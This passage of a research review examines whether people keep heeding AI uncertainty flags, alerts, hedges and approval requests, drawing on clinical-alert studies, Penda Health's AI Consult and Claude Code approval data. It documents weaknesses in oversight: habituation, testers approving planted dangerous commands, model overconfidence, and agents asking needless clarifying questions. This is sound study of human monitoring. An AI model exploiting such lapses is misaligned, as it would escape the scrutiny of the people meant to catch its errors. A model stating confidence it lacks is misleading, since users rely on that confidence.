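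It is unclear how long this remedy would keep working. Participants saw about 70 warnings each, so those in the changing group saw each design only four or five times on average. A reviewer with 200 flags a month would see each of 16 designs about a dozen times in the first month. Varying the design is also awkward when it carries information. If red means "very uncertain", a program can't use red just to attract attention.

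### From fixed rules to a model's uncertainty

Most of these flags came from fixed rules. The catheter alert appeared when a catheter had been in place too long, and a drug warning appeared when a prescription clashed with a recorded allergy. Neither measured uncertainty in a model's output, so the rates of decline above can't be used to predict how responses to uncertainty flags will change.

The arithmetic of positive predictive value (PPV) also applies to a model's uncertainty flags, since it applies to any system that divides cases into flagged and unflagged. People probably get used to these flags as they do to other repeated visual signals, because habituation depends on the repetition and not on what produced the signal.

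Reviewers probably have less reason to dismiss uncertainty flags unread than doctors have to dismiss alerts from fixed rules. Fixed rules often raise the same alert about the same patient repeatedly, whereas a flag on a new scan concerns a case the reviewer has not yet judged. The reviewer is also there to check the model, while a doctor who sees a vaccine reminder has usually opened the chart for another reason.

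In another respect, uncertainty flags may be harder to tolerate than drug warnings. A doctor can see at once why a drug warning appeared and whether the reason applies. "The model is unsure" gives no reason, so the reviewer may have to examine the whole case to find out that the flag was unnecessary. If most flags are unnecessary, the extra work could wear down even a conscientious reviewer. The nurses in San Diego kept answering COMPOSER's alerts for five months, but they received fewer than two a month and so had little chance to tire of them.

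### Do graded flags help?

A system with many false flags can separate its stronger flags from its weaker ones. A likelihood alarm does this with two thresholds. It gives a "warning" for cases that pass only the lower threshold and an "alarm" for cases that also pass the higher one.

The detector above raised 1,140 flags, of which 160 were right. Suppose a second threshold labels 160 of the 1,140 flags as alarms, and 100 of these are right. The other 980 flags become warnings, and 60 of these are right.

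| | Flags | Real problems | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | 1,140 | 160 | 14% |
| Alarms | 160 | 100 | 63% |
| Warnings | 980 | 60 | 6% |

At the lower PPVs, Wiczorek and Manzey's participants answered flags about as often as they expected them to be right. People who do the same would answer a far larger share of the alarms than of the undivided flags. But they would ignore nearly all the lower-grade warnings, which contain 60 of the 160 real problems, so the cry-wolf effect would persist there. Splitting the flags may still be worthwhile if reviewers have time for only a few hundred checks.

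Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested likelihood alarms with people who tracked a target while monitoring a numerical display. The alarms could improve how people divided their attention between the tasks without necessarily adding to their mental load, but the experiment had only four participants. Later results are mixed. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found no benefit from three levels of alert over two in a simulated cockpit, and people complied less as false alerts became more common. Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, in *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, found no benefit over ordinary alarms when checking an alarm's validity was more demanding.

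A stated probability is even more fine-grained. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn had people decide over a series of trials whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly affect whether people followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both. People may forgive a false alarm more easily when they already know from the forecast that the roads might not freeze.

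Hospitals often grade drug alerts by severity instead. Wang and colleagues mention research on whether such tiers make doctors more likely to comply. Severity tiers, like the red alerts that an AI system showed to clinicians in Kenya, can direct attention to the cases where a mistake would do the most harm. But they don't show how likely an alert is to be right. If a top-tier warning about a deadly drug interaction is wrong nine times out of ten, doctors may still learn to ignore it.

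None of these experiments on graded alarms or forecasts lasted for months. They suggest that people can use grades sensibly once they know what the grades mean. But habituation could still weaken people's response to the top grade, especially if that grade appears often.

### Flags that people accept too readily

People can also trust flags too much. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide*, Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility at a company that generates short video ads from online product catalogues. The generating models sometimes get a product wrong, for example by adding a pocket to a pair of trousers. Other AI models, called judges, look for such mistakes and flag them for human reviewers. These flags mark where a model's output is likely to be wrong, so they are closer to uncertainty flags than drug alerts are, although they don't come from the generating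 model's own uncertainty.

Five reviewers checked 120 ads, containing 562 scenes, with the judges' findings on screen. Before submitting a review, they had to give each finding a thumbs up, which copied it into their answers, or a thumbs down. They accepted 75% of the findings about products. In a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the judge's output, the product judge flagged 56 scenes, and 26 of those had a real defect, a precision (positive predictive value) of 0.46.

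Reviewers accepted 75% of the judge's flags, although only 46% of its flags were right on a separately labelled set of scenes. Agarwaal and colleagues point out that these figures need not conflict, because flags are right more often when defects are more common, and the reviewed ads probably had more of them. The formula for positive predictive value gives a rough estimate of how many flags were right on the reviewed ads. In the labelled set, the judge flagged 26 of the 29 defective scenes and 30 of the 91 sound ones. On the reviewed ads, it flagged 70% of scenes. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same there, about 65% of the reviewed scenes were defective and about 84% of the flags were right. Accepting 75% would then be slightly cautious.

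Other results from the study suggest that reviewers relied too much on the judges. Two reviewers later checked 60 of the ads with the judges' findings hidden, and on average they marked the product wrong in 26% of scenes. With the findings on screen, the majority of reviewers had marked it wrong in 58% of the same scenes. If 26% of the scenes were defective, and the judge flagged 70% of all scenes in these ads, as it did across the full 120, then at most 37% of its flags were right and reviewers accepted far too many. But people also overlook defects that nobody points out, so the true share may be higher than 26%. Nobody labelled these ads independently, so the study can't show how many of the additional marks were correct.

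The reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 findings from the judge that checked pronunciation, which had a precision of only 0.31 on its own separately labelled test. They accepted 90% of findings about garbled text on products, which are probably easy to confirm by looking, but only 61% of those about shape, colour, logos or markings.

One reviewer saw the same 60 ads with and without the judges' findings on screen, two weeks apart. Without the findings, the reviewer marked the product as wrong in 25% of scenes in the first 20 ads, 21% in the next 20 and 12% in the last 20, and the median time per ad fell from 4.4 minutes to 1.5. With the findings, the rates were 61%, 50% and 59%. The flags may have kept the reviewer attentive, but the rates could also have held steady because the reviewer grew tired and kept clicking thumbs up on the findings.

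## Can coaching and feedback keep people responding to flags?

In 2025, Penda Health, a company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, introduced AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. In the first month, its most serious alerts had almost no effect. Penda then fixed technical faults, coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues, and the share of visits that ended with a serious problem unresolved fell by about half. But the coaching period in the study was only seven weeks long, and no figures seem to have been published on whether the improvement lasted.

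AI Consult's alerts grade possible errors by the clinician, not the model's confidence in its own output, so they provide no evidence about calibration. They are relevant by analogy, because they show whether people keep responding to flags that appear many times a week.

### Green, yellow and red

Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. They are not doctors, but after three years of training and a one-year internship, they diagnose and prescribe on their own. Whenever they finish a key part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the list of medicines, AI Consult sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

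A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up marks a safety-critical problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but doesn't have to change anything.

The colours combine how likely a mistake is with how much harm it could do. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes red as marking a high probability or a high severity of harm, so a red alert can be for an unlikely but dangerous mistake.

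Penda adjusted the alerts to limit alert fatigue. In early tests, the model gave too many red alerts for missing patient history that clinicians there do not usually record. Acknowledging one red alert could also set off another. Penda added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case an alert was still coming.

### Shadow mode and the "left in red" rate

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues analysed almost 40,000 visits, handled by 57 clinicians with AI Consult and 49 without. For the clinicians without it, the program ran in "shadow mode", in which the model checked their records in the same way but Penda stored the responses without showing them to the clinicians. The stored responses show which alerts these clinicians would have received, and how often they resolved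 the problem without one.

Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response on any part of the record was red. For example, a visit counts as left in red if a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a cold, gets a red alert, and keeps the prescription. If the clinician removes the antibiotic, the model checks the record again and will probably return yellow or green.

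At the start, showing clinicians AI Consult's alerts made hardly any difference. With AI Consult, 35–40% of visits ended in red, about the same rate as in shadow mode, when clinicians didn't see the alerts.

A high rate can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and chose not to act. In the first month, many alerts arrived too late to be useful, because the program slowed down when so many clinicians used it at once and because some clinicians wrote up a visit only after the patient had left for the pharmacy. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), clinicians also often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important those alerts were.

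During that month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died after the model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw any of them, because the program did not yet show red alerts reliably or record whether anyone had acknowledged them.

The response was weak from the start, before clinicians had seen many alerts, so habituation can't explain it. A hospital that assumed its staff were tired of alerts might have sent fewer, but these clinicians first needed the alerts to arrive on time.

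### Seven weeks of coaching

During February, Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. On 1 March, Penda began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Managers and selected colleagues at each clinic explained the program's strengths and limits and coached people individually. Training sessions covered real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. Coaches also asked clinicians to write up each visit as it happened, so alerts would arrive before the patient left.

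Penda sent clinicians their own "left in red" rates and told them which decile they fell into among their colleagues. Many were surprised by how they compared. Penda also publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the program well.

The "left in red" rate fell to about 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed near 40% among those for whom it ran in shadow mode. Penda had also been adjusting the criteria for red alerts, but this should have affected both groups equally, so it can't explain the gap.

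These clinicians saw far more alerts than the nurses in San Diego, who received fewer than two a month. The typical clinician with AI Consult handled 395 visits in the study, of which around 160 would have begun with at least one red response. Clinicians at Penda became more responsive to alerts, although they should have become less responsive if this much exposure quickly wore people down.

It did not become stronger for everyone. The tenth of clinicians with the lowest "left in red" rates went from 20% or less to zero, and the middle of the group also improved considerably. The worst tenth improved at first, but their rate rose again towards the end, while the coaching was still going on. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been generally disengaged. There were only about six of them, so the relapse could be chance, but an average can hide a few people who have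 stopped responding.

Seven weeks is also too short to rule out a slow decline. If responses fell at the pace Embi and Leonard found for clinical-trial alerts, they would drop by only about a tenth in seven weeks, and the benefit of new coaching could easily hide that.

### Better responses or fewer alerts?

The "left in red" rate can fall because clinicians correct more of the problems the model points out, or because they make fewer mistakes. Korom and colleagues also report how many visits "started red", meaning that the model's first response on at least one part of the record was red. Dividing the "left in red" rate by the "started red" rate gives a rough estimate of the share of those visits that stayed red, because a visit can also turn red later.

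| | Started red | Left in red | Left in red ÷ started red |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI Consult, at first | 45% | 35–40% | 78–89% |
| With AI Consult, later | 35% | 20% | 57% |
| Shadow mode | 45–50% | 40% | 80–89% |

If clinicians had kept resolving as few red visits as before, the drop in red starts alone would have lowered the left-in-red rate to about 29%. So roughly half of the improvement came from fewer red starts and half from clinicians resolving more of the problems. Even after the coaching, more than half of the visits that started red seem to have ended red.

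The drop in red starts suggests that clinicians were learning, because the model's first response to a part of the record is based on what the clinician wrote before getting any advice on that part. Advice on an earlier part could still have improved a later one, since a fuller history can lead to a better diagnosis. But red starts also fell when Korom and colleagues looked only at the history.

It is less clear whether clinicians became better at treating patients or at writing the kind of notes that the model rates highly. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes than their colleagues. Two language models that graded the visits found 19–22% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, but physicians found only 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues say this difference may reflect Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it.

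The physicians' ratings are better evidence, because they judged the written records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI Consult. In visits from March onwards, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant.

Korom and colleagues take the larger effect from March as evidence that active deployment helps. But a calculation from their published confidence intervals shows that the increase is not statistically significant for either kind of error. The effect on errors in ordering tests shrank, from a 14% reduction to a 10% reduction. The ratings are therefore only weak evidence for coaching.

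OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded this study, helped analyze and report the results, advised Penda on developing the program, and selected the physician raters. According to *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, the reported reductions may be inflated because error rates at Penda were unusually high to begin with and the study measured diagnostic errors in a non-standard way.

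### Were the alerts worth following?

Coaching people to respond to alerts helps patients only if the alerts are informative, and most of these alerts were. This table shows how often physicians found a significant error in each part of the visit, by the model's final colour for that part.

| Final colour | History | Tests | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 33.3% | 29.4% | 46.2% | 68.1% |
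| Yellow | 22.7% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 14.5% | 30.7% | 20.5% | 33.6% |

The colours distinguished good work from bad in every column except tests, where they did not help clinicians tell the two apart. Two physicians who rated the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

Physicians found a significant error in a fifth of the diagnoses marked green and a third of the treatment plans. Clinicians who took the green tick to mean they needn't check would have missed many of these errors, but the published results don't show whether the tick made anyone less careful.

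The physicians judged that more than half of the diagnoses left in red contained no significant error. Leaving an alert unresolved was therefore often reasonable, and the ideal left in red rate is above zero. The clinicians who reached 0% may have been excellent, or may have given in to every alert. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. Ranking clinicians by left in red rate would penalise that sensible decision.

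This problem would be worse for flags that mark a model's doubtful outputs. In the worked example of 1,000 cases, 66% of the flagged outputs are right, so a careful reviewer would leave most of them unchanged. Managers who ranked reviewers by how many flagged outputs they changed would reward needless changes. They would need to check whether reviewers had found the real errors, for example by planting test cases with known answers among the ordinary ones.

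Sarah Kiptinness, one of the study's lead authors, told Time that Penda also wanted to use the colours to tell clinicians which kinds of cases they handle well and which they should study. This feedback would be about their medical skills, and they could use it without clearing every alert.

An earlier version of AI Consult shows why it matters which advice people follow. Clinicians had to press a button to get its advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician review of 1,469 of these visits from July to September 2024. In 62% of the visits, clinicians made no changes after getting the advice. They acted on 22% of the beneficial advice but 58% of the harmful advice.

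These two percentages do not necessarily mean that clinicians preferred bad advice. The reviewers considered 37 of the 115 harmful responses a major safety concern, and a later audit found that most of these involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already chosen. A clinician could "follow" such advice by leaving the plan unchanged, whereas following beneficial advice usually meant changing it. Still, a campaign that simply persuaded clinicians to follow more advice would have increased both percentages.

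### A trial without added incentives

Four days after the first study ended, a randomized trial of almost the same program began at all 16 of Penda's clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult from 22 April to 16 July 2025. They added no incentives to use it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the program but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

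Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

Clinicians followed the advice completely or partly in 77% of the alerts, but the physicians judged many of those responses unjustified. They assessed each clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice and found 716 of the 1,000 decisions unjustified. Clinicians had rejected the advice completely in 232 cases, followed it completely in 195 and followed it partly in 573. Even if every complete rejection and every complete acceptance was unjustified, the other 289 unjustified decisions must have been partial responses, which means the physicians found at least half of the partial responses unjustified.

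The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were lower with AI Consult, but the difference was not statistically significant (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The adjustment probably reversed the direction because patients in the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. The busiest clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group.

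This result is weak evidence about whether clinicians paid attention to the alerts. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure with or without AI Consult, so clinicians could have prevented few failures even by responding perfectly to the alerts. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate. One of them, Bilal Mateen, said in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

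In a review of written records from 2,000 visits, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher with AI Consult for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. This suggests that some of the advice influenced what clinicians did, or at least what they wrote down.

### Why the two studies can't show what coaching added

The 20% of visits left in red in the first study and the 23% of alerts that clinicians did not follow at all in the trial measure different things. Their similarity therefore does not show that clinicians kept responding without the extra encouragement.

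| | First study | Randomized trial |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Visits left in red | Advice followed fully, partly or not at all |
| Percentage of | All visits, including those with no red alert | 1,000 red alerts |
| Who judged the response | The model, by checking the record again | Six physicians |
| Comparison without visible alerts | Shadow mode | None reported |

The first study's rate falls when clinicians make fewer mistakes, even if they ignore every alert. The trial's figures aren't affected this way because they cover only visits with a red alert. When a clinician partly follows the advice, the model might return red, yellow or green, so the physicians' three categories can't be converted into a "left in red" rate. Some clinicians in the trial would have done what the alert advised even without seeing it, as clinicians in shadow mode sometimes did.

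Clinicians may have put less work into the alerts during the trial, judging by the length of visits. In the first study, the median visit took 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without, and the extra time was concentrated in visits with many responses from the model. In the trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. Clinicians could have become less thorough or quicker at dealing with alerts, or the two studies could have measured time differently.

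Neither study isolates the effect of coaching. In the first, Penda made AI Consult faster and more reliable, then soon began coaching every clinician who had it. By then, clinicians had also used the program for a month. Any of these changes could have lowered the "left in red" rate, and no group had the improved program without coaching.

The trial does not supply that missing group. Although it added no incentives, Penda continued its usual audits, peer review and performance feedback, which may have encouraged clinicians to respond. Penda employs just over 100 clinical officers, so many in the trial had probably also been in the first study, and some would already have had weeks of coaching. The control group probably also included people who had learned from AI Consult earlier in the year, which would shrink the difference between the groups. The published results are totals for the whole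 12 weeks, so they can't show whether responses declined after the first study's coaching period ended.

### Use before and after the studies

The longest published record of AI Consult covers the version that clinicians ran by pressing a button. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that clinicians' use of it rose from 4% of visits in February 2024 to 47% in October. Staff they interviewed said that training, support from colleagues and improvements to the program had increased their trust in it. Clinicians tended to skip it when they felt sure of a case, which is partly why Penda made the next version run automatically.

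Interest in the program therefore did not fade over the eight months as its novelty wore off. But asking for advice is different from responding to an alert that interrupts a visit. Also, in most of the visits that physicians reviewed from the last three months, clinicians asked for advice and then did nothing with it.

There seem to be no published statistics on how clinicians responded to the alerts after July 2025. The only later evidence is in the Michigan Public report, where Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, describes a visit in 2026. A four-month-old boy seemed to have a cold, but a yellow alert about his heart rate led her to listen to his heart. She heard signs of a defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri said the program's recommendations are seldom wrong but helpful only about half the time, and she still values it.

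## Do expressions of doubt from chatbots and coding agents keep users checking?

Expressions of doubt can prompt people to check an AI's answer, but no published study seems to have varied how much doubt a model expresses and then followed its users for months. The longest records come from coding agents, programs that write software by editing files and running commands. In these records, people approve more of an agent's work as they gain experience. It is unclear whether they watch the agent's work less closely or watch it at different moments.

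### Four ways to express doubt

A chatbot can hedge, decline to answer or ask a clarifying question. A coding agent can also pause for approval before it acts. None of these signals gives the user a probability.

A hedge such as "probably" may mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another, and a model may use it for both. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* warns that stated confidence may also reflect learned rhetoric rather than the model's internal uncertainty. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' internal activity contains a well-calibrated estimate of whether an answer is right, but that models represent the confidence they state separately from this estimate.

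A model can only answer or decline, so a refusal can't show degrees of doubt, and it often has nothing to do with doubt. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Most refusals came on questions about the exact words of well-known texts, and most of those refusals were about copyright.

A clarifying question is usually about what the user wants. An agent that asks whether a report should cover 2025 or 2026 may be just as likely to make arithmetic errors after getting the answer as one that doesn't ask.

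A fixed rule often determines when an agent pauses for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. It asks whether or not the model is uncertain, so users' responses to these requests can only suggest by analogy how they would respond to uncertainty signals.

### How well does stated confidence match accuracy?

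Users can also ask a chatbot for a percentage, but the percentage may not be calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored their 15 models with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average of $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong. Someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% averages 0.1875.

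Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five models did worse than the guesser. Some of them may still have been well calibrated, because a model that always states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. But a perfectly calibrated model has an expected score of at most 0.25, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367.

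In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked newer models 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, three times each. The models had either just the relevant documents or the full set. This table covers the answers that two of the models gave with at least 90% confidence.

| Model | Documents | Answers at 90–100% confidence | Average stated confidence | Share right |
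|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | Relevant only | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6-sol (OpenAI) | Full set | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Relevant only | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Full set | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy. GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident. When given only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in every answer, but a sixth of the answers were wrong and a user could not have told which. None of the six models declined to answer, although the scoring gave them no reason to.

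The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, which exaggerated overconfidence. Sánchez first found that 72% of the six models' wrong answers came with confidence of 80% or more. After provisional corrections to the grading, this fell to about half.

Stated confidence can also be useless on a particular task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify the answer written by a teenager. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to whether the choice was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong.

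A user who learns over several weeks how to interpret one model's confidence may have to start again after an update. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* notes that updates can change both the quality of a model's answers and its calibration.

### Does doubt lead to checking?

Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue in *Keeping Agents Honest* that a phrase such as "I'm not sure…" motivates people to verify an answer. Similarly, people in an experiment by Kim and colleagues reported more internet searches after first-person hedges. Asisof and colleagues studied verification in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145. They found positive effects on the user experience, so encouraging people to check doesn't have to make a product unpleasant to use.

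Users who checked the AI's output using its own explanations reported lower trust and reliance than those who went to the information sources, but found the process smoother. Expertise helped users avoid over-reliance and verify efficiently.

People who read explanations may trust a model less without catching more of its errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked data that an AI had extracted from documents. Explanations from a language model let them work quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. An explanation may repeat a mistake in the answer that checking a source can reveal. In the small study *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered correctly 11 times despite a wrong answer from ChatGPT, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases.

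Users can rely on signals of doubt instead of checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw uncertainty shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

People who saw a score for each step did fewer internet searches and opened fewer of the links provided. They seem to have used the scores in place of outside evidence. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy. Each display estimated and drew uncertainty differently, so the level of detail may not have caused these differences.

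Hedged wording can also lower trust, as it did initially among the gig drivers. A company that wants people to keep using its product may therefore have a reason to make it hedge less, even if hedging makes them check more.

### Disclaimers that never change

Many chatbots always display a disclaimer, such as one saying that the AI can make mistakes. It appears beside both right and wrong answers, so it can't show people which ones to check.

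Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, had people plan events such as a camping trip. In the first of two experiments, 200 people could ask for an AI's advice. In the second, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. They had removed a key step from each piece of advice. The instructions warned that AI systems can make mistakes and suggested checking important information. People who used the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information.

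The disclaimer was therefore not enough, but we can't tell from the experiments whether it helped a little, because they had no group that saw no disclaimer. Other studies had mixed results. In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), people's trust in advisory texts averaged 3.94 out of 5 and was generally high whichever disclaimer they saw. But *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that a general warning made people less likely to pick up an AI's biases, though they still made more errors than people who worked without AI.

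TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that a review of the research judged warning labels a potentially weak safeguard. None of these experiments tested a disclaimer over months. People probably habituate quickly to a disclaimer that never changes, and companies can also remove it. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* describes companies removing medical disclaimers.

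### When does an agent stop to ask?

A clarifying question is harder to overlook than a disclaimer, because the agent waits for a reply. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined 500,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

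Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude is somewhat calibrated about its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. Many of its stops have little to do with doubt. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for a sample of stops. In 35%, the agent offered a choice between approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague or incomplete request, and in 12% it asked for passwords or other access.

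Researchers can test whether agents ask at the right moments by leaving information out of a task. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran 100 such sessions with each of three models. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none.

Agents can ask too many questions as well as too few. *LHAW* (2026) found that in 38% of the trials where GPT-5.2 asked anything, it asked for needless clarification. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that compares several draft programs asks many unnecessary ones.

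As with flags, needless questions give users a reason to answer without thinking, and an agent that asks nothing may still have misunderstood the task.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Users of Claude Code can approve each action or let the agent proceed without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

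Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that people who still received permission requests approved 97% of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do not approve everything they are shown.

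These figures could mean that users are paying less attention, clicking "approve" out of habit and then turning the requests off. They could also mean that users have shifted their attention from approving every step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong. Anthropic's February research favours the second explanation, while its August announcement says the 97% suggests that many users click through reflexively.

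A high approval rate doesn't show whether people are checking, because most commands are harmless and deserve approval. A better test includes a command that people should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers blocked it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

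This is strong evidence that having users approve each step protects poorly against rare dangers, and it suggests that attention can fall within a single session. However, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

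In ordinary work, people say they adjust their attention to the risk. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges. In addition, 69% of respondents reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping an agent when necessary.

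Users who read an agent's approval request carefully may still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that a request may show a short, routine-looking command without showing what it will do to the user's files.

### Do more interruptions mean more attention?

The rise in interruptions is the main evidence that users' attention has moved, but people interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

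Anthropic also counts interruptions per turn, and a turn with automatic approval may contain more actions. Suppose a new user's turns average four actions and an experienced user's average ten. The new user, interrupting 5% of turns, would then interrupt 1.25 times per 100 actions. The experienced user, interrupting 9% of turns, would interrupt 0.9 times per 100 actions, which is less often per action than the new user.

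Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have needed to intervene less because Claude had improved.

Anthropic also compared new users with experienced ones rather than following individuals over time. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when Anthropic published in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, and people who disliked giving the agent that much freedom may have stopped using it. Either could raise the rate of automatic approval among experienced users without anyone changing their behaviour.

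Since August 2026, an automated check has reviewed each action Claude takes by default for most individual and small-team subscribers. When the check blocks a risky action, Claude looks for a safer route or asks the user. Users should therefore see fewer requests, and more of those should be important, much like selective flags. People might read them more closely, but the announcement gives no figures on whether they do.

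### The same reviewers over seven months

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 individuals who reviewed code from AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. These people submitted 11,429 reviews over seven months in 2025. Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half.

Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8% of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code. In the later half, 52% of reviewers approved more often, while 28% approved less often.

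Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned from experience that the code deserved more trust, had too much to review, or become habituated. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload, because reviewers who approved more also tended to comment less.

But better code would also produce this pattern of more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers comment mostly when they find something to fix. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality.

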